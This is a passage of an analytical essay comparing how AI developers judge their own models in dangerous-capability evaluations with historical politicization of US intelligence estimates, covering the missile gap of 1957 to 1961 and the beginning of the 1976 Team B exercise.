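# Developer incentives in AI evaluation compared with the politicization of weapons intelligence

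## Weapons estimates, AI model evaluations and the meaning of politicization

Politicization means bending an assessment, or its presentation, toward what an interested party wants. Without that party's interest, the assessors would have judged the same evidence differently. Scholars mostly apply the term to government intelligence agencies, which assess foreign threats for the political leaders who appoint their chiefs. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are in a comparable position because they test their own models for dangerous capabilities and earn money by releasing those models.

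American weapons intelligence has a long public record of disputes over whether the interests of those involved biased its judgements. The most prominent disputes concerned the missile gap (1957 to 1961), the Team B exercise (1976) and the estimate of Iraq's weapons (2002). AI developers' record of judging their own models is much shorter, dating from about 2023. Whether the older record helps us understand the newer one depends partly on how similar the two kinds of assessment are.

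### How agencies write an estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a joint written judgement by the US intelligence agencies, in which agencies that disagree can record their dissent. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), a guide for members of Congress, describes NIEs as the most formal strategic analysis the agencies produce. NIEs are forward-looking, cover only foreign developments, and do not compare foreign forces with American ones.

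The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes the process as it stood around 2008. A senior official, a senior military officer or the chair of a congressional committee requests an estimate, and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies, authorises it. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts under the Director, writes terms of reference, which set the questions and divide up the drafting. A lead drafter writes the text, and experts in each agency comment on it. According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, agency representatives then meet to settle the wording line by line and assign a level of confidence to each key judgement. The CIA's spying arm vets the sources. Finally, the heads of the agencies approve the text as a board, and it goes to the president, senior policymakers and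 Congress. The process can take two or three weeks when rushed, or many months; an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme took seventeen months. Policymakers take no part in the drafting or coordination, which a CIA description of the process lists among the guarantees of independence.

A dissent is a recorded disagreement with a finding by a person or body that helped produce the finding. Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, explained the rules of his day in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (1976). The estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the intelligence agencies. The other intelligence chiefs could not overrule him, even by a clear majority, and he could not make them agree. Each could concur, concur with a comment, or dissent in a footnote under his own title. Dissenters could write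 almost anything at almost any length, though custom discouraged them from saying "I told you so" or questioning the other side's sanity.

Kent valued the footnote largely because a chief who had stated his views in the text had less reason to take them privately to his superiors. Kent describes a briefing at which an Air Force general interrupted to tell President Eisenhower that he disagreed with a finding on Soviet military strength. Eisenhower asked whether the objection was in a footnote. When he learned it was not, he had the Director withdraw the paper and take it back through coordination. No other agency shared the general's view, so it became a footnote under the Air Force's name, where readers could see both the objection and how little support it had.

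John McLaughlin, a deputy director who had run the coordination process, told the 9/11 Commission that negotiation watered down judgements, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### From a test of an AI model to its release

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Testers may ask the model exam questions, give it a task and some software tools to see how far it gets, or compare how people perform with and without its help. The result is a score or a count of completed tasks.

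The developer's staff then turn the score into a finding by comparing it with a capability threshold, a level of capability set in the developer's own policy at which stronger safeguards or other duties apply. The threshold may be described in words rather than as a number. For example, if a model crosses it by giving substantial help to an untrained person who wants to build a weapon, staff must decide whether a high score on a virology quiz is evidence enough that the model can do so. The developer publishes its results in a system card, which accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards, or in a risk report, a published argument about how much danger its models pose and why. Its executives decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the developer's models or reviews its risk findings,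 may take part in this process, though before release it generally needs the developer's consent.

The step from a score to a finding is the least constrained. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University policy brief, proposes that readers of a claim about AI check what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the test supports the claim. It applies these checks to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which even experts with doctorates score only 65 per cent. The brief concludes that a high score is fair evidence that a model can answer such questions in those three sciences, weaker evidence of competence across specialised science in general, and little support for the claim that the model can reason at a graduate level.

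The brief is mainly about companies that overstate what their models can do, but a test for dangerous capabilities can either overstate or understate them. A model may answer virology exam questions correctly and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. A model that fails a task may succeed with better instructions or more attempts. A developer that wants its model to stay below a threshold can therefore dismiss a high exam score as book knowledge and accept a failed task at face value.

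Intelligence analysts have to assess what others are trying to hide. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, a study of two American intelligence failures, Jervis (2010), a political scientist who had advised the CIA, calls their work "a game between hiders and finders" in which the hiders usually have the easier job. An AI developer owns the model it is assessing and can repeat the test, so it has less excuse for ignorance than an analyst estimating a foreign arsenal. But outsiders may know as little about an unreleased model as the analyst knows about the arsenal.

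### Four forms of politicization

In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), the political scientist Joshua Rovner defines politicization as "the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences". He divides it into a direct kind, in which policymakers bully analysts, and an indirect kind, in which they send subtler signals about the answer they want and the rewards for giving it. Paul Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA, uses a wider definition in *The Perils of Politicization* (2010) that also counts public statements that use intelligence to mislead. Together, the two accounts cover four forms, which should be distinguished because they leave different evidence.

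Most people imagine politicization as a direct order to change a finding. During the Vietnam War, Pillar writes, the Johnson administration and the military command wanted to show progress and pressed intelligence officers to revise their estimates of enemy troop strength. The officers gave way by leaving certain militias out of the total, which kept the headline figure below the maximum the command would accept. The fuller picture appeared only in the footnotes and back pages. The equivalent in an AI company would be an executive who tells the testing team whether to report a result above or below the threshold.

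Analysts can slant their judgements towards what their customers want without being ordered to. They learn what those customers want to hear from speeches, meetings and the reception of earlier papers, and they know that an unwelcome paper can bring a cutting remark, a reputation for disloyalty or exclusion from the next meeting. Pillar compares most intelligence judgements to a sliding lever rather than a switch, because they concern how strong or how likely something is, and a slight push will move the answer where the evidence is balanced. His example is from August 1964, when analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from intercepted messages whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. An agency historian later described the question as an "analytic coin toss". The analysts reached the conclusion the administration wanted, that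 there had been an attack, but later research suggests that they were wrong.

Dissent does not reliably protect against this, because it can come from worry about offending a policymaker as well as from a better reading of the evidence. Kent recalls a 1962 meeting at which Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, asked his colleagues to withdraw an estimate on Laos. Hilsman had heard President Kennedy say something about policy there and thought the estimate might now offend him. The chairman refused, and Hilsman dissented from the whole estimate in almost a thousand words.

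An intelligence agency may have its own interest in a finding, separate from what its customer wants. The Congressional Research Service warns that estimates can come to reflect agency perspectives, for instance when a judgement about a threat has large implications for the size and shape of American forces. Pillar thinks that intelligence officers seldom slant their work toward their private political opinions, because objectivity is part of their professional self-respect. That offers some reassurance about individuals, but less about institutions with budgets to defend. Institutional self-interest is the form of politicization that fits AI developers most closely. The company that makes the finding also sells the model, so bias can arise without pressure from an outside customer.

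The remaining form of politicization is selective public use of a sound finding, in which assessors do honest work and someone else shows the public only the convenient part. Public use is harmless in itself. In 1962, for example, the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson showed the United Nations photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and the sites did exist. Rovner classes cherry-picking as neglect because leaders who do it are ignoring intelligence rather than altering it. That distinction makes sense when analysts write the estimate and politicians give the speech, but less so for an AI developer, which does both and whose readers may be unable to tell whether a slant entered during testing or in the write-up. A wider definition of politicization that includes cherry-picking is therefore more useful for this comparison.

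Scholars also disagree about how common politicization is. Pillar holds that direct pressure on analysts is rare, often fails, and accounts for a small share of politicization, while analysts' anticipation of what policymakers want affects most intelligence judgements to some degree. Rovner treats politicization as a serious breakdown in the relationship between intelligence and policy, in which friction is normal. Betts (2025) argues in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that the intelligence process had been insulated from policymakers' pressure since its beginning, with "only manageable exceptions", until a sudden breakdown in recent years. Jervis, writing about the Iraq estimate, dismisses the crudest form of politicization. He takes more seriously what psychologists call motivated bias, in which analysts come to believe the convenient answer and so avoid the painful choice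 between pleasing the customer and keeping to professional standards.

Betts and Pillar disagree partly because they count different things as politicization. Betts means pressure from policymakers, while Pillar includes any influence, whether or not anyone notices it, so a reader could accept much of what both say. The rest of their disagreement is about evidence, and Pillar's position is vulnerable there. He concedes that very few instances can be proved, because nobody can show what the same intelligence service would have written under a government that wanted something different. It is hard to say what would count against a claim that the influence is nearly everywhere and mostly invisible.

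### Telling it from honest error

An estimate can be wrong in a way that suits someone even if nobody distorted it. Jervis distinguishes a mismatch between an estimate and later facts from a failure to do what good analysts could have done with the information they had. Critics tend to conflate the two and infer from a wrong estimate that the process behind it was bad.

Take the estimate of 1962 that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Pillar includes it in his list of politicized episodes, since the officials who issued it knew that the opposite conclusion would embarrass the Kennedy administration, which had publicly played down the possibility. Kent himself gave another reason, which Jervis reprints: the analysts "could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake". Both explanations fit the error equally well, so the error cannot decide between them.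 (Nor does a correct answer clear anyone. An assessor who leans toward the customer will sometimes be right by luck.)

How the finding was produced is better evidence, and the clearest sign is a draft that changes when the evidence has not. According to Pillar, some months after the Cuban crisis John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, sent back a pessimistic draft on Vietnam and told the analysts to listen to more optimistic officials. They revised it. Events later proved the original draft right, and McCone apologised to the analysts. Few cases are as clear, because directors rarely make such apologies.

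Uneven scrutiny is a subtler sign of politicization. Pillar describes managers who ask harder questions of an unwelcome draft, demand more proof for it and return it more often. Hard questions alone don't prove politicization, and Rovner wants policymakers to be free to attack sloppy work. According to a summary of his argument in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Jervis suspects that observers will see either due diligence or a demand for a different answer, depending on which side of the underlying debate they are on. A useful inquiry would therefore compare how the same reviewers handled welcome and unwelcome results. At an AI developer, it could count how often staff repeated or reinterpreted a test after a result above the threshold and how often they did so after a result below it.

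Comparing an internal text with the published one can reveal dropped caveats. According to Rovner, politicized assessments play down ambiguous data and present their findings with unusual certainty, and their producers are slow to reconsider them when contrary information arrives. An assessment can do much of this through wording, without making a false statement. Pillar points out that "true, except for" and "false, except for" may introduce logically identical judgements but leave readers with opposite impressions.

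Asking the people involved is of limited help. Jervis notes that people often cannot reconstruct how they reached a judgement, and that analysts may find it more shameful to admit giving in to pressure than to admit an honest mistake. He puts more weight on whether bodies without the same interest reached the same conclusion, whether the assessors had reached it before the interest arose, and whether they resisted pressure on a related question. If disinterested bodies made the same mistake, interest is not needed to explain it, though it may still have made the assessors sound more certain. This comparison is weaker evidence if the other bodies relied on the same poor sources.

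### Four questions to ask of any assessment

Motives are hard to observe, so it is easier to begin with how people's work is organized. The four main questions are who makes the finding, who uses it, which kind of error is rewarded, and who can check it.

Many agencies together make the findings in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), and one director is responsible for them, whereas an AI developer usually makes the finding in a dangerous-capability evaluation alone, against a threshold it wrote. The users of an NIE are mainly officials with policies to defend. A developer's findings go first to its own executives, who must decide whether to release the model, and then to customers, the public and governments. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify models by risk.

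The incentive to overestimate or underestimate depends on who is making the estimate. An armed service may gain from an overestimate of the enemy it has to match, and a president who has promised progress in a war gains from an underestimate. An AI developer has reasons to err in both directions. A high score on a capability test helps sell the model, while a finding that the same model has crossed a danger threshold can mean delay and extra safeguards. A general suspicion that companies exaggerate, or that they minimise, is therefore too crude. Judging the likely bias requires asking how much a given result would have hurt the company.

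Agencies that take part in an NIE can check its text against their own intelligence and print their disagreement in it, and the intelligence committees of Congress receive the finished estimate. Outside scholars mostly cannot see it, and some observers quoted by the Congressional Research Service regard this lack of scrutiny as a weakness of estimates on broad subjects. Outsiders can test the AI models that are available to the public, but they cannot test an unreleased model, or a version without its safeguards, unless the developer gives them access. By the time they can test the public version, the developer has already decided to release it.

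## 1957 to 1961: the missile gap and estimates by interested services

The missile gap was a widespread American belief between 1957 and 1961 that the Soviet Union was about to have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The belief was false. The United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union in those years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Historians often attribute the error to the interests of the armed services. The US Air Force wanted money for bombers and missiles, and it gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force. The lowest came from the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funds.

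### The estimates from 1957 to 1961

The Soviet government announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American analysts had not expected usable Soviet ICBMs until 1960 or 1961. They then brought the date forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing note *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957).

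That December, the agencies issued a special estimate, the CIA's *Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviet Union to have up to 10 prototype missiles by the new date, and judged that it could have 100 about a year later and 500 after two or at most three years. Their direct evidence of ICBM testing was four launches from a range in Kazakhstan, two of which had put satellites into orbit. The Air Force concurred. The Army objected that the first missiles would have a shorter range, and the Joint Staff doubted that proper ICBM tests had begun, but neither disputed the figure of 500 in the estimate's conclusions.

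By August 1958 the expected dates had slipped, which a later review by the CIA (1959) attributes to the Soviets testing fewer missiles than expected. In the State Department's text of *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the agencies expected ten prototypes during 1959 and thought the Soviets could have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. They warned in a footnote that they had chosen 100 and 500 "arbitrarily" to give some measure of Soviet capacity, and that the numbers did not represent what the Soviets needed or would stockpile. They also admitted that they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy the missile. A November review from the files of the CIA (1958) called the threat so far "largely psychological in nature".

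The agencies first forecast a probable Soviet missile force in NIE 11-8-59, which they approved in February 1960. They now counted missiles on launchers rather than all missiles built. The State Department's text of the estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, gives 35 for mid-1960, 140 to 200 for mid-1961 and 350 to 450 for mid-1963. The Army and Navy favoured the bottom of the range for 1961. The Air Force's figure of 185 was also within the range, and every agency thought more than 200 was unlikely by then. The Air Force dissented over the later years, forecasting 385 for mid-1962, 640 for mid-1963 and 880 for mid-1964.

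The dissent was about what Soviet leaders wanted. Most agencies thought the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if one seemed imminent, and that they would not pay for a crash programme that still left them open to retaliation. The Air Force's intelligence chief believed they sought "decisive military superiority" and that the cost would not stop them. Both sides agreed that Soviet industry could build the larger force.

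By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single forecast, so they charted three possible programmes in their estimate. The Director of Central Intelligence chose the middle one, the Air Force the highest, and the Army and Navy the lowest. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, counts 36 dissenting footnotes in that estimate. The table compares the forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

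| Estimate | Forecast for | Agreed or Director's figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | no dissent | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | between the services' figures | about 200 | about 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
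| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |

The State Department, the Air Force, and the Army and Navy jointly each argued a position in a separate section of an annex to the June 1961 estimate, released by the CIA (1961). Three months later the agencies cut their figure for the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented again, putting the force at about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and forecasting about 250 for mid-1963, according to the State Department's text of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

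### How analysts reached the numbers

The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (published by the CIA and the Kennedy Library). In 1955 American attachés counted 28 Soviet Bison bombers at an air show near Moscow. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They projected production from the floor space of the Moscow plant, two shifts of workers, a "learning curve" of rising efficiency, and a second plant that they expected the Soviets to build. They arrived at roughly 500 bombers, which was also the number that American targeting studies suggested the Soviets would need.

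CIA economists undermined this forecast by studying the numbers on the bombers' tails. They saw planes numbered 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none from 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, and concluded that the plant was building in batches of five rather than ten. According to Kaplan, the Air Force then kept the figure of 500 but changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The 1957 and 1958 estimates describe the figure as arbitrary, which is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it.

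Missiles had no tail numbers for analysts to read, so the Air Force again reasoned from floor space and learning curves, this time using photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. Parkinson and Potter report that the low forecast in NIE 11-8-59 represented the output of one missile plant and the high forecast represented the output of two. The agencies also worked backward from American targets, calculating that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very sure of severely damaging American bomber bases. They then asked how close to that number Soviet leaders would try to get. In the foreword, they called their judgement of Soviet force goals the critical feature of the estimate.

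In the State Department's text of a 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet missiles, the agencies admit that an exhaustive re-examination had not established a production rate or positively identified any operational launch site beyond the test range. They believed that production was under way because the tests had gone well and enough time had passed. The U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower had suspended its flights there for sixteen months because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control.

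The Air Force kept its own list of suspected launch sites. In early 1960 it briefed the heads of the other agencies on the list without giving the data to the interagency missile committee. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to formally request the data from his own service. A working group then assessed about 95 locations. It confirmed the test range and rated four other locations possible, none probable, and most of the rest doubtful or worse.

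Roland Inlow, a senior CIA missile analyst, looked for the traces that a large programme should have left. Judging by American experience, he estimated that 500 operational missiles would require as many as 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. Gaps in the photographs might hide individual launchers, but they could not easily hide so many workers and factories. The Air Force replied that intelligence collectors were missing the evidence. A CIA paper of 1968, filed with the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), states that the estimators followed the rule that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean that there was no deployment. The rule was sensible in 1958, when the Soviets had barely begun testing, but it became harder to defend with each year that nothing turned up.

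The meaning of the numbers also changed. The 1957 and 1958 figures described what the Soviets could build, but many readers took them as forecasts. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviets "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future". His successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that there was no gap, and that intelligence now dealt with what the Soviets probably would do. Senator Lyndon Johnson called in Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, to explain "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles replied that the agencies now had more evidence about the Soviet programme.

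Estimating the probable force was an improvement, since it removed an arbitrary number from the calculation. But an administration under attack for spending too little on defence was announcing the change in an election year, and the senators could not easily tell whether new evidence or convenience lay behind it. (The argument continued inside the agencies. In June 1961 Hilsman of the State Department asked in a footnote for an estimate of the largest force that the Soviets could have as well as the probable one.)

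### Leaks and the 1960 campaign

Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force, helped bring the dispute into politics. His source was Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who now worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM. By Kaplan's account, Lanphier had heard from Air Force contacts that the Soviets were testing many more missiles than the CIA admitted. In August 1958 Symington took him to see Dulles. Dulles had the interagency committee investigate, and it found no support for the claim. The committee suspected that Lanphier's contacts had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

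Lanphier had noticed a real inconsistency between the CIA's count of Soviet ICBM tests and the forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 operational missiles by 1959 or 1960. The CIA had counted only six tests, and in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty test flights before it was ready for use. Lanphier, whose company stood to gain from a large Soviet programme, concluded that the CIA had miscounted the tests, while Dulles and his staff slowly concluded that the forecast was wrong.

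Symington took the claim to Eisenhower, who was not persuaded. The president had already asked his staff secretary to find out what had happened to the predicted bomber gap, and he knew how much of that forecast was assumption. He could not cite the U-2's findings to his critics because Congress did not know the aircraft existed. Most Democratic critics therefore relied on the Air Force's figures, unaware of how much the other agencies disagreed.

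John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his presidential campaign, telling a television interviewer in October 1960 that the Soviets would be "ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war". Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows from a declassified letter that Dulles had already briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. The estimates left out American forces, so Kennedy could not tell from them whether there was a gap.

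Kennedy did not need the Air Force's figures to make his case. American plans in the late 1950s provided for about 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. Set against those plans, even the lowest forecast in the estimate in force that July, about 140 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, meant a gap. The Army and Navy's figure of about 50, which did not, appeared in the estimate of 1 August, a week after his briefing. (Kaplan places such low Army and Navy figures in the February estimate, but its text does not bear him out.)

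### The photographs that ended the dispute

In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, which ended the flights over their territory. That August the CIA recovered film from the first successful mission of its Corona reconnaissance satellites. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but this one mission photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together.

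Coverage mattered more than image sharpness because analysts had to show that missiles were absent. While large areas remained unphotographed, the Air Force could argue that the missing missiles were there. A Corona mission in December 1960 photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk in northern Russia, and the pictures of June and July 1961 showed two ICBM complexes. As coverage grew, analysts found that other suspected sites had no missiles or were in an early stage of construction.

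In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the ICBM force scarcely existed. Analysts treated his report as tentative support for other evidence of a small force, since he was one man and he contradicted four years of estimates. They also learned that a missile other than the ICBM in the forecasts had exploded on the test range in October 1960. The ICBM in the forecasts was too large for convenient military use and could not be kept fueled for long. The CIA later concluded that in 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few and wait for better models.

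In early September 1961 a panel of outside missile experts reviewed the new evidence and concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 operational launch pads. The revised estimate followed on 21 September. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap in print, published its main finding in the Washington Post.

### How far interest explains the error

The ranking of the estimates supports the view that each service's interests influenced its figures. The Air Force was never below the agreed range, and the Army and Navy were never above it. Parkinson and Potter write that the footnotes of August 1960 "supported the short-term interests of the individual services". The Air Force's conduct is stronger evidence than its high figures. Between February and August 1960 it raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 to 700, although the search in between had found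 no operational sites. It also withheld evidence from the committee that was supposed to examine it, and dissented even after the satellite photographs. However, much of this account comes from CIA authors, and the CIA was the Air Force's rival. The CIA was trying to enter military intelligence, which government directives had left to the armed services until the late 1950s.

Self-interest does not explain the estimates of December 1957 and August 1958. The Army and Navy accepted the figure of 500 even though it favoured a competitor for funds, and so did the CIA and the State Department, which had no missiles to buy. Under Jervis's test, agreement among bodies with different interests suggests another cause. The State Department's later positions are also hard to explain by self-interest. It leaned toward the high end of the range in February 1960, and in June 1961 it forecast a larger force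 than the majority did.

Shock and deception could mislead all the agencies at once. Sputnik showed that many Americans had underestimated Soviet engineers, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took advantage of their surprise. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the actual number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power.

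The rest of the error came from real ignorance. In a draft briefing of February 1961, Kent, who oversaw the estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers, but could not refuse them for such an important weapon. The August 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, in the State Department's text, had already called its projections for later years "highly tentative".

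A comparison of British and American estimates helps to separate these causes. British analysts worked from very similar raw intelligence, perhaps the same, but estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately, so the evidence did not make the American figures inevitable. They also had no share of the American defence budget to protect, which gives some support to the theory that service interests biased the American estimates. But for most of the period their estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles were poor, so independence from Washington did not make them better judges in general. According to the comparison, the results came from different British and American assumptions and a degree of conservatism in both intelligence services.

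Lack of information about Soviet missiles and alarm over Sputnik best explain why every estimate was too high. The services' interests explain well why their estimates differed as they did, and why the Air Force was so slow to concede. Those interests also did indirect harm. The low Army and Navy figures were the closest to the truth, but Kaplan reports that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because the motive behind them seemed obvious.

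In the CIA's 1968 paper, Howard Stoertz concludes that the estimates "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it". He blames the Soviet successes of 1957 and the public comparison of estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones, which intelligence officers had not made. This is partly fair, since the agencies did not publish their estimates and had marked the early figures as arbitrary. But Stoertz had worked on Soviet matters for the office that produced the estimates, and he wrote the paper for possible use by the Director with a new administration. He does concede that the agencies "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects. The estimates also looked steadier than the evidence was, because the estimators revised their early dates gradually, as Stoertz writes they had intended to.

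### Who made, used and checked the estimates

The intelligence agencies produced the estimates jointly, but the services that would have to match or destroy the Soviet force supplied much of the analysis. The estimates went officially to the president, defence planners and Congress, and unofficially to candidates, journalists and contractors, often in the Air Force's version. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending them to contractors, so analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, received only Air Force figures. They tested their conclusions against what they thought were cautious assumptions of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, not knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

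High estimates of Soviet missile strength benefited the Air Force, missile manufacturers and Eisenhower's opponents, while low ones suited the Army, the Navy and an administration defending its budget. The estimators had more to fear from underestimating, which might have left American bombers exposed to a surprise attack, than from overestimating, which cost money.

The other agencies could check the finding only as far as each service shared its information. The outside experts on missiles were a weaker check than they appeared. In August 1959 their standing panel noticed that the Soviets had carried out fewer tests than it had expected and correctly rejected the idea of a crash programme, but it still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. Several of its members came from missile companies or the services' own missile programmes. The same was true in 1961, when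 the panel, with a different membership and access to the satellite photographs, reached the right answer and helped to end the dispute.

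## 1976: Team B and outside review by the estimate's critics

Team B was a group of outside experts who used the US intelligence agencies' secret evidence in 1976 to write a rival assessment of Soviet nuclear forces. This was competitive analysis, in which a second team judges the same evidence independently. The president's intelligence advisers had asked for it because they thought the agencies were underestimating the Soviet Union, and they helped pick the reviewers. The members of Team B's most prominent panel already agreed with the advisers. The panel exposed some weak reasoning in the official estimates, but its own forecasts were mostly wrong.

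### How the exercise came about

After overestimating Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, the estimators began to underestimate them. In 1964 they expected the Soviets to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter by Garthoff, a former State Department official. The Soviets ended up with 1,371 by that date. Even the Air Force, which usually dissented in favor of higher numbers, had predicted no more than 900. The agencies counted existing missiles accurately in these years, but their long-range forecasts were too low because they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack.

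Policymakers were also putting pressure on the estimators. In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted Congress to pay for a missile defence system, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that a large new Soviet missile carried several separately aimed warheads, or soon would. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*, which draws on the archives, recounts that the estimators disagreed and kept to their finding, although the Director of Central Intelligence made them add compromise language. In 1973 a later Director, William Colby, abolished the office that drafted the NIEs and gave the work to individual officers, whom he told to keep in close touch with the White House's national security staff. Pulcini thinks he may have been trying to prevent a harsher reorganisation. The old office had shielded the estimates from political pressure, but many officials thought it ignored outside views.

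In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *Foreign Policy* that American officials had systematically underestimated Soviet missile deployments. Cahn, a former arms-control official and critic of Team B, writes in the newspaper article *How We Got Oversold on Overkill* that Wohlstetter was accusing the Defense Department, though people often describe this as a charge against the CIA. The conservatives who took up the cause targeted the NIEs. They opposed détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union, which the estimates supported to some extent.

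The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who reported to the president on the agencies' performance, shared the critics' view of the NIEs. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to order a competitive analysis. Colby, with the unanimous support of the intelligence chiefs, replied that the board should first examine the estimate then under way. The board did so, found weaknesses, and asked again in April 1976. By then George Bush had replaced Colby, and Ford was facing a challenge from hard-liners in his own party. Bush agreed, which Pulcini and Cahn both see as an election-year concession.

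In 1966 a State Department official had proposed a similar review, in which a group of insiders and outsiders would reconsider Soviet intentions. A White House aide dismissed the proposal as "another Gaither panel", referring to a 1957 panel that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear capabilities.

### A panel of critics with a one-sided question

Bush's representatives ran the exercise, and members of the advisory board took an active part in choosing the reviewers. Three panels, each with access to the agencies' data, studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, defences against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms control agency, and Daniel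 Graham, a retired general who had headed the Defense Intelligence Agency and had already complained about the NIEs.

Team B's members write in the introduction to *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that the organisers had "deliberately selected" them from analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They were asked to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the NIEs' authors believed and, if so, to explain where the NIEs had gone wrong. They were not asked to consider whether the agencies were exaggerating the threat.

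The minutes of the panel's meetings, in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), show that the members saw their role as advocacy. At the first meeting, in August, they agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". A week later Pipes told them that if they reached a different view of the threat, they should argue it as strongly as possible. They also considered sending the draft to Wohlstetter, Edward Teller and John Foster for criticism. Teller and Foster were two of the three members of the advisory board's committee on the NIEs.

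One-sided argument can be useful if someone equally able argues the other side and a neutral person judges between them. The agencies' analysts were writing the regular annual estimate rather than arguing the other side, and the estimate covered far more subjects and had to accommodate many opinions. Some of the analysts worked for the armed services and agreed with much of the panel's thinking. When the two sides debated, the agencies sent relatively junior specialists against famous opponents. The closest thing to a judge was the advisory board, which had already declared the NIEs too optimistic.

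The panel also had at most twelve weeks to read the material and finish a draft, and its members admitted that this was not enough.

### The two technical panels

The missile panel considered whether Soviet missiles were accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos. At a joint meeting in September, Roland Herbst said his group believed Soviet guidance instruments were better than the NIEs estimated. He acknowledged that there was no data on the quality of the guidance systems in two of the newest missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19.

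Charles Lerch and Jim Drake spoke for the air defence panel. Drake thought Soviet defences could probably reduce an American bomber attack to about 10 to 15 per cent of the original force. Lerch objected that the NIE had judged the matter by making a net assessment, a comparison of Soviet with American strength, although the estimates were supposed to cover only foreign forces. Both said they had too much data to evaluate in the time available.

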